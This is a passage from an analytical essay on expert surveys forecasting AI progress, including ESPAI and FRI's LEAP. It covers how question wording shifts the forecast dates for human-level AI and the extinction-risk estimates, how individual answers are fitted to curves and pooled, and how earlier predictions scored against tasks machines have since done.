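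The dates for individual tasks suggest that the HLMI group did not think very hard about the most difficult tasks. In 2023 respondents expected machines to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22 years and to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics in 27. Yet they expected HLMI, which covers every task that people do, in only 24 years. These forecasts don't quite contradict each other, because a machine could surpass people at everything without solving problems that people have failed to solve. But the HLMI forecast leaves almost no extra time for tasks harder than the 39 in the questionnaire.

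One result, however, supports the shorter HLMI forecast. Grace's team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The projection assumes no acceleration, so it will be too long if progress speeds up. It also covers one area at a time, and the slowest area will take longer than the typical one.

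It is unclear which group to believe. The HLMI answers may be too early because people overlooked the hardest tasks, or the FAOL answers may be too late because people had just spent several minutes thinking about obstacles. Surveyors could settle much of this by asking a random part of the sample the FAOL question without the preceding list of jobs and with the no-disruption instruction added.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

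The second effect occurs even when the event and its definition stay the same. ESPAI gives half of its respondents fixed years and asks how likely the event is by each year. It gives the other half fixed probabilities and asks for the year by which the event reaches each probability. Each person gets the same form throughout the survey. Someone with a settled opinion would describe the same curve of probability over time either way.

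In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Grace and colleagues' 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced later dates when respondents were given the years.

This difference is stronger evidence of a framing effect than the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because both groups were dating the same event. It is also larger than the change in the combined HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. A newspaper that reported only one group's answer could have said that machines would overtake people before 2041 or after 2056, depending on the group.

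The papers contain no explanation, but respondents may treat the numbers in the question as hints. A person who sees three future dates may take the last as the far end of the reasonable range and assign high probabilities only to that date. A person who has to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely is thinking about when it will come, and may give less thought to the possibility that it never will.

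Grace's team does not know which form of the question is more accurate and gives both equal weight. It did the same in 2022, so the wording can't explain why the combined forecast fell from 37 years in that survey to 24 in 2023. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was below the 2022 figure.

### Percentages and odds

Ezra Karger and colleagues at FRI reported a much larger effect in 2023. When people gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. In another version, people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

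If AI researchers reacted the same way, ESPAI's extinction figures would be worth very little. In her reply to critics, Grace doubts that the result applies to AI researchers. She describes the people in the experiment only as "a group of respondents", and leaves open whether people with a strong quantitative education would show the same effect.

Grace's first argument is about rounding. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels they should give a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for much smaller chances, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

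She also points to the spread of the answers. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and some gave 50%. If 5% were a clumsy way of writing "practically zero", the higher numbers would need reinterpreting too, and it is hard to see what else they could mean. It would be just as odd if the people who answered 10% or more meant what they wrote while almost everyone who answered 5% did not.

These are good arguments against the idea that respondents hold tiny probabilities but report them badly. They are weaker against a more worrying possibility, that respondents have no definite probability in mind. Such a person might write 5% after a question about percentages and "1 in 10 million" after a paragraph about lightning, with equal sincerity, without either number being their true belief.

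Grace's other points address that possibility more directly. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. If reflecting on rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give lower numbers than the rest, since they have had more time to come across such examples. They give similar or somewhat higher numbers, though they may have thought about it because they were worried.

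She adds that even if the effect were common, the low answers would not necessarily be better. This seems right, because lightning is a poor comparison for a new technology. Its odds come from counting actual deaths. A list of rare events may also pull answers down, much as a percentage scale pulls them up. The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so we can't tell which change mattered. A useful next step would be to give some of ESPAI's respondents the odds version.

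ESPAI's own extinction questions show a far smaller effect, but the answers break a rule of probability. In 2023, one random group estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine. But the difference in opinion may be smaller than the gap between the medians, because answers bunch at 5% and 10%.

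### Three scenarios with no way out

In LEAP's first wave, FRI described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. They did not say how likely each scenario was.

The slow scenario is fairly ambitious. In it, AI systems can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Robots in some homes can make a cup of coffee and unload the dishwasher. An online critic objected that people who expect less progress have no option to choose, and that making this the lowest option makes it look like the least anyone could expect. The critic noted that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, did not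 expect household robots of roughly this kind until 2032.

One of the report's authors replied that the phrase "best matching" solves this problem, since a person who expects stagnation can still choose the slow scenario as the nearest. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Sceptics could therefore answer, but their answers are counted together with those of people who expect dishwashing robots by 2030. The reply also doesn't address whether the scale influenced everyone else. ESPAI's organisers could measure such an influence because they had a second wording to compare with, but this survey had none, so the size of any influence is unknown.

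Another mistake was to report predicted vote shares as probabilities. FRI first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Two panelists could both answer 23% for the rapid scenario and still disagree about the chance that a majority will choose it. One might be sure that opinion will be divided and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", which leaves no chance of a majority. The other might see a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everybody will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will.

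The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who published a full breakdown of the error, seems to have played an important part in persuading the Forecasting Research Institute to present the figure as a predicted share of the panel. Strictly speaking, that share is the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will think "rapid" fits best.

The organisers asked indirectly because no measurement can decide whether the world of 2030 is closer to one long description or another, but they can count votes and reward the panelists who predicted them well. The drawback is that readers will almost inevitably misinterpret the resulting number, as FRI itself did at first.

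### Questions that assume something

ESPAI's instruction to assume undisturbed science makes the HLMI date earlier, and readers can correct for this with their own estimate of the chance of disruption. For example, a reader who sees a 10% chance that a disaster will prevent HLMI that would otherwise have arrived by 2047 would lower the 2023 forecast for that year from 50% to 45%. A smooth curve through the published points (10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047) puts the new even-odds date at about 2051. This four-year correction is small next to the effects above, and the usual headline, "AI researchers expect human-level machines by 2047", leaves it out.

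Questions that assume HLMI exists are more contentious. Thomas Dietterich's complaint about the survey's existential-risk perspective fits them well, because respondents must imagine a machine that sceptics doubt anyone will build.

A question that asks people to assume an event doesn't require them to expect it, and they can still answer that probably nothing terrible would follow. But picturing something in detail may make it seem more likely or more dangerous, and reports of the results tend to leave out the assumption.

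In the 2023 survey, respondents estimated the chance of something like extinction both with and without assuming HLMI, which partly tests whether the assumption affects their answers. If it had frightened people, or just removed their doubts about whether HLMI will ever exist, the estimates that assumed HLMI should have been higher, but both medians were 5%. Answers bunched at 5% and 10%, which could hide a modest difference but not a large one. According to Grace, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

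Dietterich's complaint applies more strongly to a question about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. The question begins with the words "Some people have argued the following" and presents the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. It includes no counterargument. The median respondent chose "even chance" (41–60%) when asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

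Two other questions did not include the argument. Respondents gave a median chance of 20% that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and 80% after thirty years. They gave a median chance of 10% that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession after two years, and 60% after thirty. A smooth curve through the figures for faster progress gives about 35% after five years, somewhat below the answers that followed the one-sided argument. The argument may have persuaded some people, but the gap could equally come from differences between the questions, since "dramatically" need not mean tenfold and people can find an argument broadly correct without accepting its numbers.

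### What the inconsistencies imply about the error

If one researcher says 2035 and another says 2070, at least one is far off, but the average of thousands of such answers may still be good because errors in opposite directions cancel. A framing effect shifts the average itself, so surveying more people would make the average for each wording more precise without narrowing the gap between them.

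This puts a minimum on the error. Call a date correct if it is the 50% year that someone would give after weighing all the available evidence properly. Wherever that year lies, its distances from two rival answers must add up to at least the gap between them, so the larger distance is at least half the gap:

Larger error ≥ |date A − date B| ÷ 2

Different forms of the HLMI question gave 2040 and 2057 for the same event, so at least one of those dates was wrong by eight and a half years or more. If HLMI and FAOL are really the same event, the less accurate of their two dates was off by at least about 34 years in the 2023 survey and 28 years in the 2024 survey. If respondents had good reasons for 20 of the 56 years in the 2024 gap, the minimum error for that year drops to 18 years. The actual errors could be much larger, because both dates could be too early or both too late.

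The combined 2023 date of 2047 averages over the two wordings, to which one group answered 2040 and the other 2057. If the correct year is between those two, the average is off by ten years at most. If it is earlier or later, the average is further off than one group's answer. The survey gives no way to tell which case applies.

An average also depends on which wordings go into it. The headline HLMI date combines answers to the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions but leaves out FAOL. The midpoint between the two 2024 dates is 2070, 28 years after the figure that made the news. The kind of average also matters for the extinction experiment. The ordinary mean of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 17,000.

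Averaging answers across wordings makes a headline figure less dependent on any one phrase, but it doesn't make the figure accurate. Comparisons over time are more reliable, as long as the organisers keep the same wordings in the same proportions. Between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, the date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier and the date for FAOL 66 years earlier. Wording can't explain why both dates moved earlier, though it leaves the dates themselves uncertain by decades.

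## How does a single headline figure come out of thousands of answers?

The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from 1,714 people, who each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The ESPAI team cleans these roughly five thousand pairs, fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves to get one date. Most of the choices in this process barely change the date, but one can change it by decades.

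### From three points to a curve

When cleaning their 2023 data, Grace and colleagues dropped only about 8% of the 17,793 answers about dates for HLMI, jobs and tasks. Most of the dropped answers were incomplete or gave an event a lower probability by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Where someone had typed "2033" instead of a number of years, the team changed it to 10.

For each remaining answer the team looks for a gamma distribution, one of a family of smooth curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Two numbers define a gamma curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. If F(*t*) is the curve's value *t* years from now, and the respondent gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the years *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the best curve is the one with the smallest total squared error:

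Fit error = [*p*₁ − F(*t*₁)]² + [*p*₂ − F(*t*₂)]² + [*p*₃ − F(*t*₃)]²

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. In the bad cases, the curve matches two of the points but misses the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which means odds of several thousand to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

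### "Never", and dates beyond the range

The 2023 analysis replaces "never" with 100 million years. That number is arbitrary, but Grace and colleagues report that its exact size made no difference. In 2022 they used the largest number that any other respondent gave. If someone answers "never" for all three probabilities, their curve stays near zero for centuries, as it should.

Curve fitting handles a partial "never" worse. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and 50% within 50, but thinks the chance will never reach 90%. No gamma curve fits all three answers closely. The one with the smallest squared error runs through the first two points and passes 99% within two centuries, so the researcher's doubt about whether HLMI will ever arrive is lost. This hardly affects the date at which the average crosses 50%, but it makes the average too high at distant dates.

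The fixed-year questions have a different problem, because they stop at 40 years for HLMI and at 50 years for full automation of labour (FAOL). Any later date comes from the shape of the curve. This is not serious for HLMI, since 2047 was only 24 years away and respondents had given probabilities for 20 and 40 years. But the FAOL date of 2116 was 93 years away. In Adamczewski's tables of raw answers, the median respondent who received fixed years gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, and at least 15% of them gave it no chance in that time. Their three zeros are compatible with any date after 2073, or with FAOL never happening. For half the sample, the FAOL date is therefore an extrapolation from answers that contain very little information about it. Adamczewski's own run of the original method gave 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116, while his HLMI date matched the published one exactly.

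### Averaging the curves

Once every person has a curve, the team takes the ordinary mean of all the curves at each year:

Average curve at year *t* = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F*ₙ*(*t*)] ÷ *n*

If we averaged the years people gave, a handful of answers would swamp the rest. In the raw answers to the HLMI question, the mean wait for a 90% chance is about 457,000 years, while the median is 50 years. A mean that large can result from just one person in 220 saying "never" if the analyst enters that answer as 100 million years.

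Adamczewski prefers to take the median of respondents' probabilities for each year. The median conveniently gives the same curve whether it is taken across probabilities or across years. He admits that little else recommends it, and rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

The choice between medians and an average curve matters less for the 50% date than for the dates at lower and higher probabilities. Among people who were given probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while the group's average curve crosses 50% after 17. Among those who were given years, the median was about 40 years and the average curve crosses 50% after about 34. Using medians would therefore move the HLMI date about three to six years later. This accounts for a few years of the gap between ESPAI and LEAP, because the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians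 for LEAP.

Early in the curve, a confident minority raises the mean. When asked about the next ten years, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance, but the mean was 18.3% because at least 15% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more. The widely quoted "10% by 2027" partly reflects their answers. Late in the curve, a minority who are still doubtful lower the mean. An average curve therefore rises earlier and levels off later than a median curve made from the same answers.

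### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski made three changes that affect the numbers. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, used the median instead of the mean, and merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
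| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The headline date moves 26 years later, almost entirely because he merged HLMI and FAOL. The new curves had a minimal effect, despite the poor individual fits, and changing the measure of fit error also had a minimal effect. When he kept HLMI and FAOL separate, his 50% dates were very similar to the original ones.

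In the last column, the merged forecast reaches 80% before either of the forecasts that went into it. This is a result of using the median, not an error. A median reaches 80% as soon as half of the respondents do, whereas an average can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of them remain close to zero, however sure the others are.

He argues for merging the two questions because they describe nearly the same event and readers will remember only one number, however many are published. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. He also points out that the original authors already merge the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which differ by 17 years, so they have little basis for objecting to merging in principle.

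The counter-argument is that the FAOL answers may be late for bad reasons, such as the list of difficult jobs that precedes the question, and so may not deserve half the weight. The merged date also depends on weighting the questions equally, a choice that no evidence supports or contradicts. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, quotes the reanalysis and offers a bet to people who expect AI much sooner than the median expert does. The title is fair if it means that most people have heard only the earlier of the two dates. Adamczewski's method gives almost the same date as the 2047 figure when applied to the same question, so his reanalysis does not reveal an error in that figure.

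### Two ways to pool probabilities

The mean of several probabilities is known as a linear pool. With *n* people and equal weights:

Linear pool: *P* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*) ÷ *n*

The main alternative works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds pool averages the logarithms of everyone's odds and converts the result back into a probability:

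Log-odds pool: log[*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)] = the average of log[*pᵢ* ÷ (1 − *pᵢ*)]

Log-odds pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose five people estimate the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%. The median is 5%, the linear pool 17.2% and the log-odds pool 4.1%. Changing one answer at a time shows whose answers affect each result.

| Answers | Median | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
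|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 70% | 5% | 17.2% | 4.1% |
| The most worried person says 20% instead of 70% | 5% | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| The least worried person says 0.001% instead of 0.1% | 5% | 17.2% | 1.7% |

The most worried person contributes 14 of the 17.2 points in the linear pool. The least worried person contributes almost nothing, and changing their answer from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand would barely affect the result. The same change would have a much larger effect on the log-odds pool.

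A linear pool is right for a reader who thinks one of the five people has the correct view of the problem but has no idea which one. The chance of disaster is then the average of their five figures. A linear pool is also the safer choice when the very low and very high answers are careless.

The log-odds pool makes sense if people who give extreme answers have good reasons for them. It also handles news consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too, whereas the linear pool's odds in the example above would rise by only 39%. However, a single answer of exactly 0% makes the log-odds pool zero, whatever the other answers are.

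Pure log-odds pooling doesn't work for ESPAI because, as Adamczewski found, many respondents answer 0% or 100%, and those answers have infinite log odds. One can raise every probability below some floor to that floor, and lower high ones to a matching ceiling, but the result depends heavily on where these limits are. He found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly like a log-odds pool with limits of 10% and 90%. Those limits seem too strict for a survey that asks half its respondents for the years in which they would give exactly those probabilities.

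Real answers about extinction are lopsided, like the five in the example. In the December 2024 round, respondents to ESPAI's general question on human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, according to Portfolio. Across the question's three wordings, the mean was 18.2%, with 51% of people answering at least 10% and 26% answering at least 25%. The 49% who answered below 10% contributed at most 4.9 points to that mean, so the other half contributed at least 73% of it.

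The median and the mean are equally honest summaries. The median, 10%, describes a researcher in the middle of the field. A reader who trusts all respondents equally and needs one probability for a decision has a reason to use the mean, 18%. Changes over time can also show up in one and not the other. Between 2023 and 2024, the median on the general question doubled from 5%, while the mean rose by only about two points. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes of HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

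### Unsure people and people who disagree

The same average can come from shared uncertainty or from disagreement. If a hundred researchers each give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, their average is 50%. It is also 50% if fifty of them are certain that HLMI will arrive by then and the other fifty are certain that it won't.

For a yes-or-no event there is an exact way to separate the two kinds of spread. If *P* is the mean of everyone's probabilities, then:

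*P*(1 − *P*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of the *pᵢ*

The uncertainty in the pooled forecast is the average uncertainty within each respondent's forecast plus the variance between forecasts, which measures disagreement. For the general extinction question in 2023, Grace and colleagues give a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The total is therefore 0.162 × 0.838, or 0.136. Disagreement accounts for 0.23², or 0.053, which is 39% of the total, and respondents' own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

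The HLMI dates also reflect both individual doubt and disagreement between respondents. A typical respondent who was given probabilities and asked for dates gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50, a wide range for one person. Among the middle 70% of those respondents, the date for an even chance ranged from 7 to 50 years away, so the disagreement is about as wide as the doubt. They all saw the same form of the question, so the difference between the two forms can't explain the disagreement. For FAOL, opinion is closer to the imaginary second group. Adamczewski found that people's probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%.

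The respondents may not realise how far apart they are. When Grace's team asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

Published charts can add to the confusion because the shaded band around ESPAI's average curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average itself. The band gets narrower as more people answer, and Grace and colleagues warn that the thinner band in 2023 does not mean that opinions converged. For the extinction question, a similar interval would be only 1.2 points either side of the mean, while the middle half of the answers spans 19 points.

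Adamczewski suggests shading the range of the middle half of respondents instead. In his merged forecast, the median probability of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents put it below 1% and another quarter above 60%. A band covering 95% of them would fill almost the entire chart. He is more confident about this change than about any of the others, and it is the one most worth copying, because a reader who sees only "20% by 2048" could easily think researchers broadly agree on a low chance.

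Asking more people won't help if everyone is unsure, but if confident people disagree, some of them must be badly wrong, and comparing their reasons is worthwhile. Events may also begin to settle the disagreement, since about 15% of the 2023 respondents who were given probabilities thought HLMI had at least even odds of arriving by 2030.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

If 1,714 people each miss the true date by about 20 years, independently of one another, the average will typically miss by half a year. But AI researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and see the same new products, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If σ is the typical individual error and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, then:

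Typical error of the average = σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*]

If people's errors had a correlation of 0.25, the combined forecast of all 1,714 people would miss by 10 years on average, no better than that of four independent people. Nobody knows the real correlation, but the 17-year gap between the two forms of the HLMI question shows that shared errors exist. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other fields, but leave open how far that applies to their own.

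Sometimes the average is too cautious. Suppose that three people start from even odds and that each finds a separate piece of evidence, four times as likely to turn up if the event is coming as if it isn't. Each of them says 80%, and so does any average. But someone who had all three pieces would multiply 4 by 4 by 4 and get odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%. Extremizing tries to recover this lost information by pushing the pooled forecast further from 50%:

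log-odds after extremizing = *a* × log-odds of the pool, with *a* greater than 1

In the example, the right value of *a* is 3. If all three people had read the same article, the right value would be 1, and a higher value would make the forecast overconfident. Forecasters normally choose *a* by checking which value would have worked best on past questions, but ESPAI has no past questions about extinction or HLMI with known answers.

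Setting *a* to 1.5 would lower the 2024 mean for extinction or disempowerment from 18.3% to 9.6%, while setting it to 1 would leave the mean unchanged. A value near 1 seems more reasonable because researchers in one field share so much of their evidence. The formula also treats 50% as everyone's starting point, and few people would start there on human extinction.

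## How have earlier predictions about AI turned out?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of HLMI or human extinction, but other predictions can already be checked. People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, the predicted dates for some of ESPAI's narrower tasks have passed, and forecasters have answered questions about 2025 and 2026 that resolve within months. The accuracy of these predictions has varied. ESPAI's 2016 respondents got the pace of progress roughly right, its 2022 respondents expected AI to need years for tasks it had already done, and more recent forecasters have often underestimated the next models.

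### Dates named since the 1950s

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine of roughly human ability. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author had given a range.

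Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Even so, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest people but far enough away that their careers may be over before anyone can check. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy, so the data did not support the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

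Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgment on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and someone predicting human-level AI gets no feedback. Their finding that experts and non-experts were indistinguishable came from a mistake, though it had seemed to confirm this expectation. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The analysis had used a column recording how each person arrived at a date, and counted everyone labeled "expert authority" as an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

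Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who made them. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. Only 8% of the AGI researchers gave a date more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% of the others. The samples are tiny, but the tendency to predict AI about twenty years ahead seems weaker among ordinary AI researchers, the group ESPAI surveys, than among AGI researchers.

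Grace's group also cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeated statements by the same person. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median predicted date of 2033 for AGI researchers who made predictions after 2000 and 2051 for other AI researchers. It also reports that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. People with startling predictions are presumably more eager to announce them, so the record of bold public predictions makes experts look worse than an anonymous poll would.

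The six predictions from before 1980 all gave dates less than 30 years ahead, and all failed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that a larger early survey was less optimistic. But the computer scientists who told Donald Michie in 1972 that adult human intelligence was 20 years away were also wrong, and the 50-year mark passed in 2022.

Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 clustered around the same number of years ahead as the rest. This is weaker evidence against the other predictions than it seems, because failed predictions are bound to be short-range. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could fail by 2012 only if it named a year less than 42 years ahead.

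### Which tasks machines have done, and when

ESPAI's narrow tasks are a better test because respondents gave probabilities and the tasks are far more specific than "human-level AI". In 2016, half of the respondents gave the years by which each of 32 tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median 50% dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys with the year when, in his judgment, a machine first did each task. His comparison stops in early 2023.

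| Task | 50% date given in 2016 | 50% date given in 2022 | Year done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 (disputed) |
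| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best people at the game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by early 2023 |
| Do telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | Not by early 2023 |

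By Alexander's dates for all 32 tasks, machines did six tasks four or five years before the median date forecast in 2016 and five within a year of it. Another five tasks passed their forecast dates with no machine able to do them. The early tasks mostly involved language and code, while the overdue ones were mostly games and physical work.

Levermore (2023) graded the same list in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He judged that machines had done 10 of the tasks, and estimated from the 2016 answers that respondents had expected about 9. The forecasts were also reasonably accurate within each probability range. Machines had done none of the 4 tasks that respondents gave less than a 10% chance by then, 6 of the 20 they gave 10–49%, 3 of the 7 they gave 50–89%, and the one they gave more than 90%.

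These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The score would have worsened to about 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times further off, and to 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times nearer, so the respondents' overall sense of pace was about right.

The forecasters were less good at telling which tasks were more likely than others. Giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although that figure could only be known afterwards. Their ranking did contain some information, since randomly shuffling their probabilities among the tasks would give a worse score, about 0.27 on average. (Levermore tried one shuffle and got 0.31.) But that information was only enough to offset the penalty they risked by giving different tasks different probabilities.

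Ten successes out of 32 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because one good language model can do several of the tasks. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year later, the 2016 panel would have looked much too optimistic in February 2023.

A stronger test is now possible because 15 of the 32 tasks had a 50% date of mid-2026, ten years after the 2016 survey. If the medians were accurate, about half of the 15 should be feasible by now, and machines had already done six by early 2023. The remaining nine include assembling any Lego set and writing a top-40 song. The medians were about right if machines have managed only one or two of these nine, and too late if they have managed six or seven. Respondents who answered in the other format gave probabilities for 2026 directly, so those can now be scored too.

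The dates predicted for the 2023 list are only starting to arrive. Respondents gave AI at least even odds of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and likewise of being able to fine-tune a language model without help.

### Why two honest graders can disagree

A task is "feasible" if a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year, which nobody can observe when no laboratory has tried. Levermore counted a task only if someone had publicly done it, and allowed a year for the work. He thinks this probably makes his total too low. Angry Birds may be overdue because few well-funded teams care about it. *Atari early* mentions that the website of a contest for Angry Birds programs cited the survey as pressure to do better.

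The wording of the tasks can also make it hard to judge whether they have been done. One task is to play "all Atari games" better than professional testers, without saying which Atari machines count. AI Impacts' *Atari early* took the phrase to mean Atari 2600 games and concluded that the task was probably feasible already. Levermore later marked it as not done. In AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, the StarCraft 2 task requires a machine to win at least half of its games against the best players "given a video of the screen". This excludes a program that reads its units' positions directly from the game's software, however well it plays. Levermore changed his mind about StarCraft after readers of his post on the Effective Altruism Forum sent him sources.

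The most instructive dispute is over whether AI had completed the history essay task. In the LessWrong comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader gave a GPT-3.5 essay a 5 or perhaps a 6, which is not a high mark. Levermore thought GPT-4 would pass but left the task marked as not done. Marking it as done would have worsened the panel's Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, even though the panel's 50% date for the task was 2023. This is because his method rounds each forecast down to the last probability a respondent had given, so it counted this task as a 10% forecast.

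Alexander's article is similarly inconsistent. One of his tables counts speech transcription and creating a video of a scene from a new angle as done, and the next table, for the 2022 survey, counts both as not done. Levermore's 90% range for the number of finished tasks is 7 to 15. The 2016 panel's expectation of 9 looks respectable anywhere in that range, so the disputes don't overturn the general result, but they do make it pointless to compare two panels whose Brier scores differ by a few hundredths.

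### The failure of 2022

In the summer of 2022, Grace's team asked a new sample about the same 32 tasks, several of which machines had already done. The median respondent expected a poker program good enough for the World Series in 2027, although a program had already beaten elite professionals in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alexander's judges thought it could do five more of the tasks, which respondents had expected to be four to ten years away.

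Part of this can be excused. Anyone who grades a forecast a few months after it was made can only find events that came early, because nothing has had time to be late. The five ChatGPT tasks also reflect a single surprise rather than five separate ones. And when a question asked about something that already existed, respondents may have reasonably assumed it meant something harder. But that last excuse does not cover the ChatGPT tasks, which machines had not yet done when people answered. Respondents gave those tasks much the same dates as everything else. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did.

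His explanation is that many people answer with a number of years that sounds right, such as three for something easy, five to ten for something of medium difficulty and fifty for something hard. Those numbers happened to be about right in the 2016 survey but not in the 2022 survey. One commenter on Levermore's post concluded that the 2016 panel had been lucky. The commenter rejected the alternative explanation that progress became unpredictable after mid-2022, because the 2016 panel's correct predictions include things that ChatGPT first did at the end of 2022.

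The accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was probably not just luck, since random dates would have done clearly worse. But the 2022 answers are good evidence that most respondents had not checked what existing systems could do. That is understandable when, for example, a specialist in robot arms is asked about poker. It also means that surveying researchers is not the same as surveying people who follow AI progress.

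### Should anyone have seen the revisions coming?

The HLMI dates have their own kind of record, although none has come due. A forecaster who expects to give a higher probability next year should give it today. More exactly:

Chance given today = average of the chances the forecaster expects to give later

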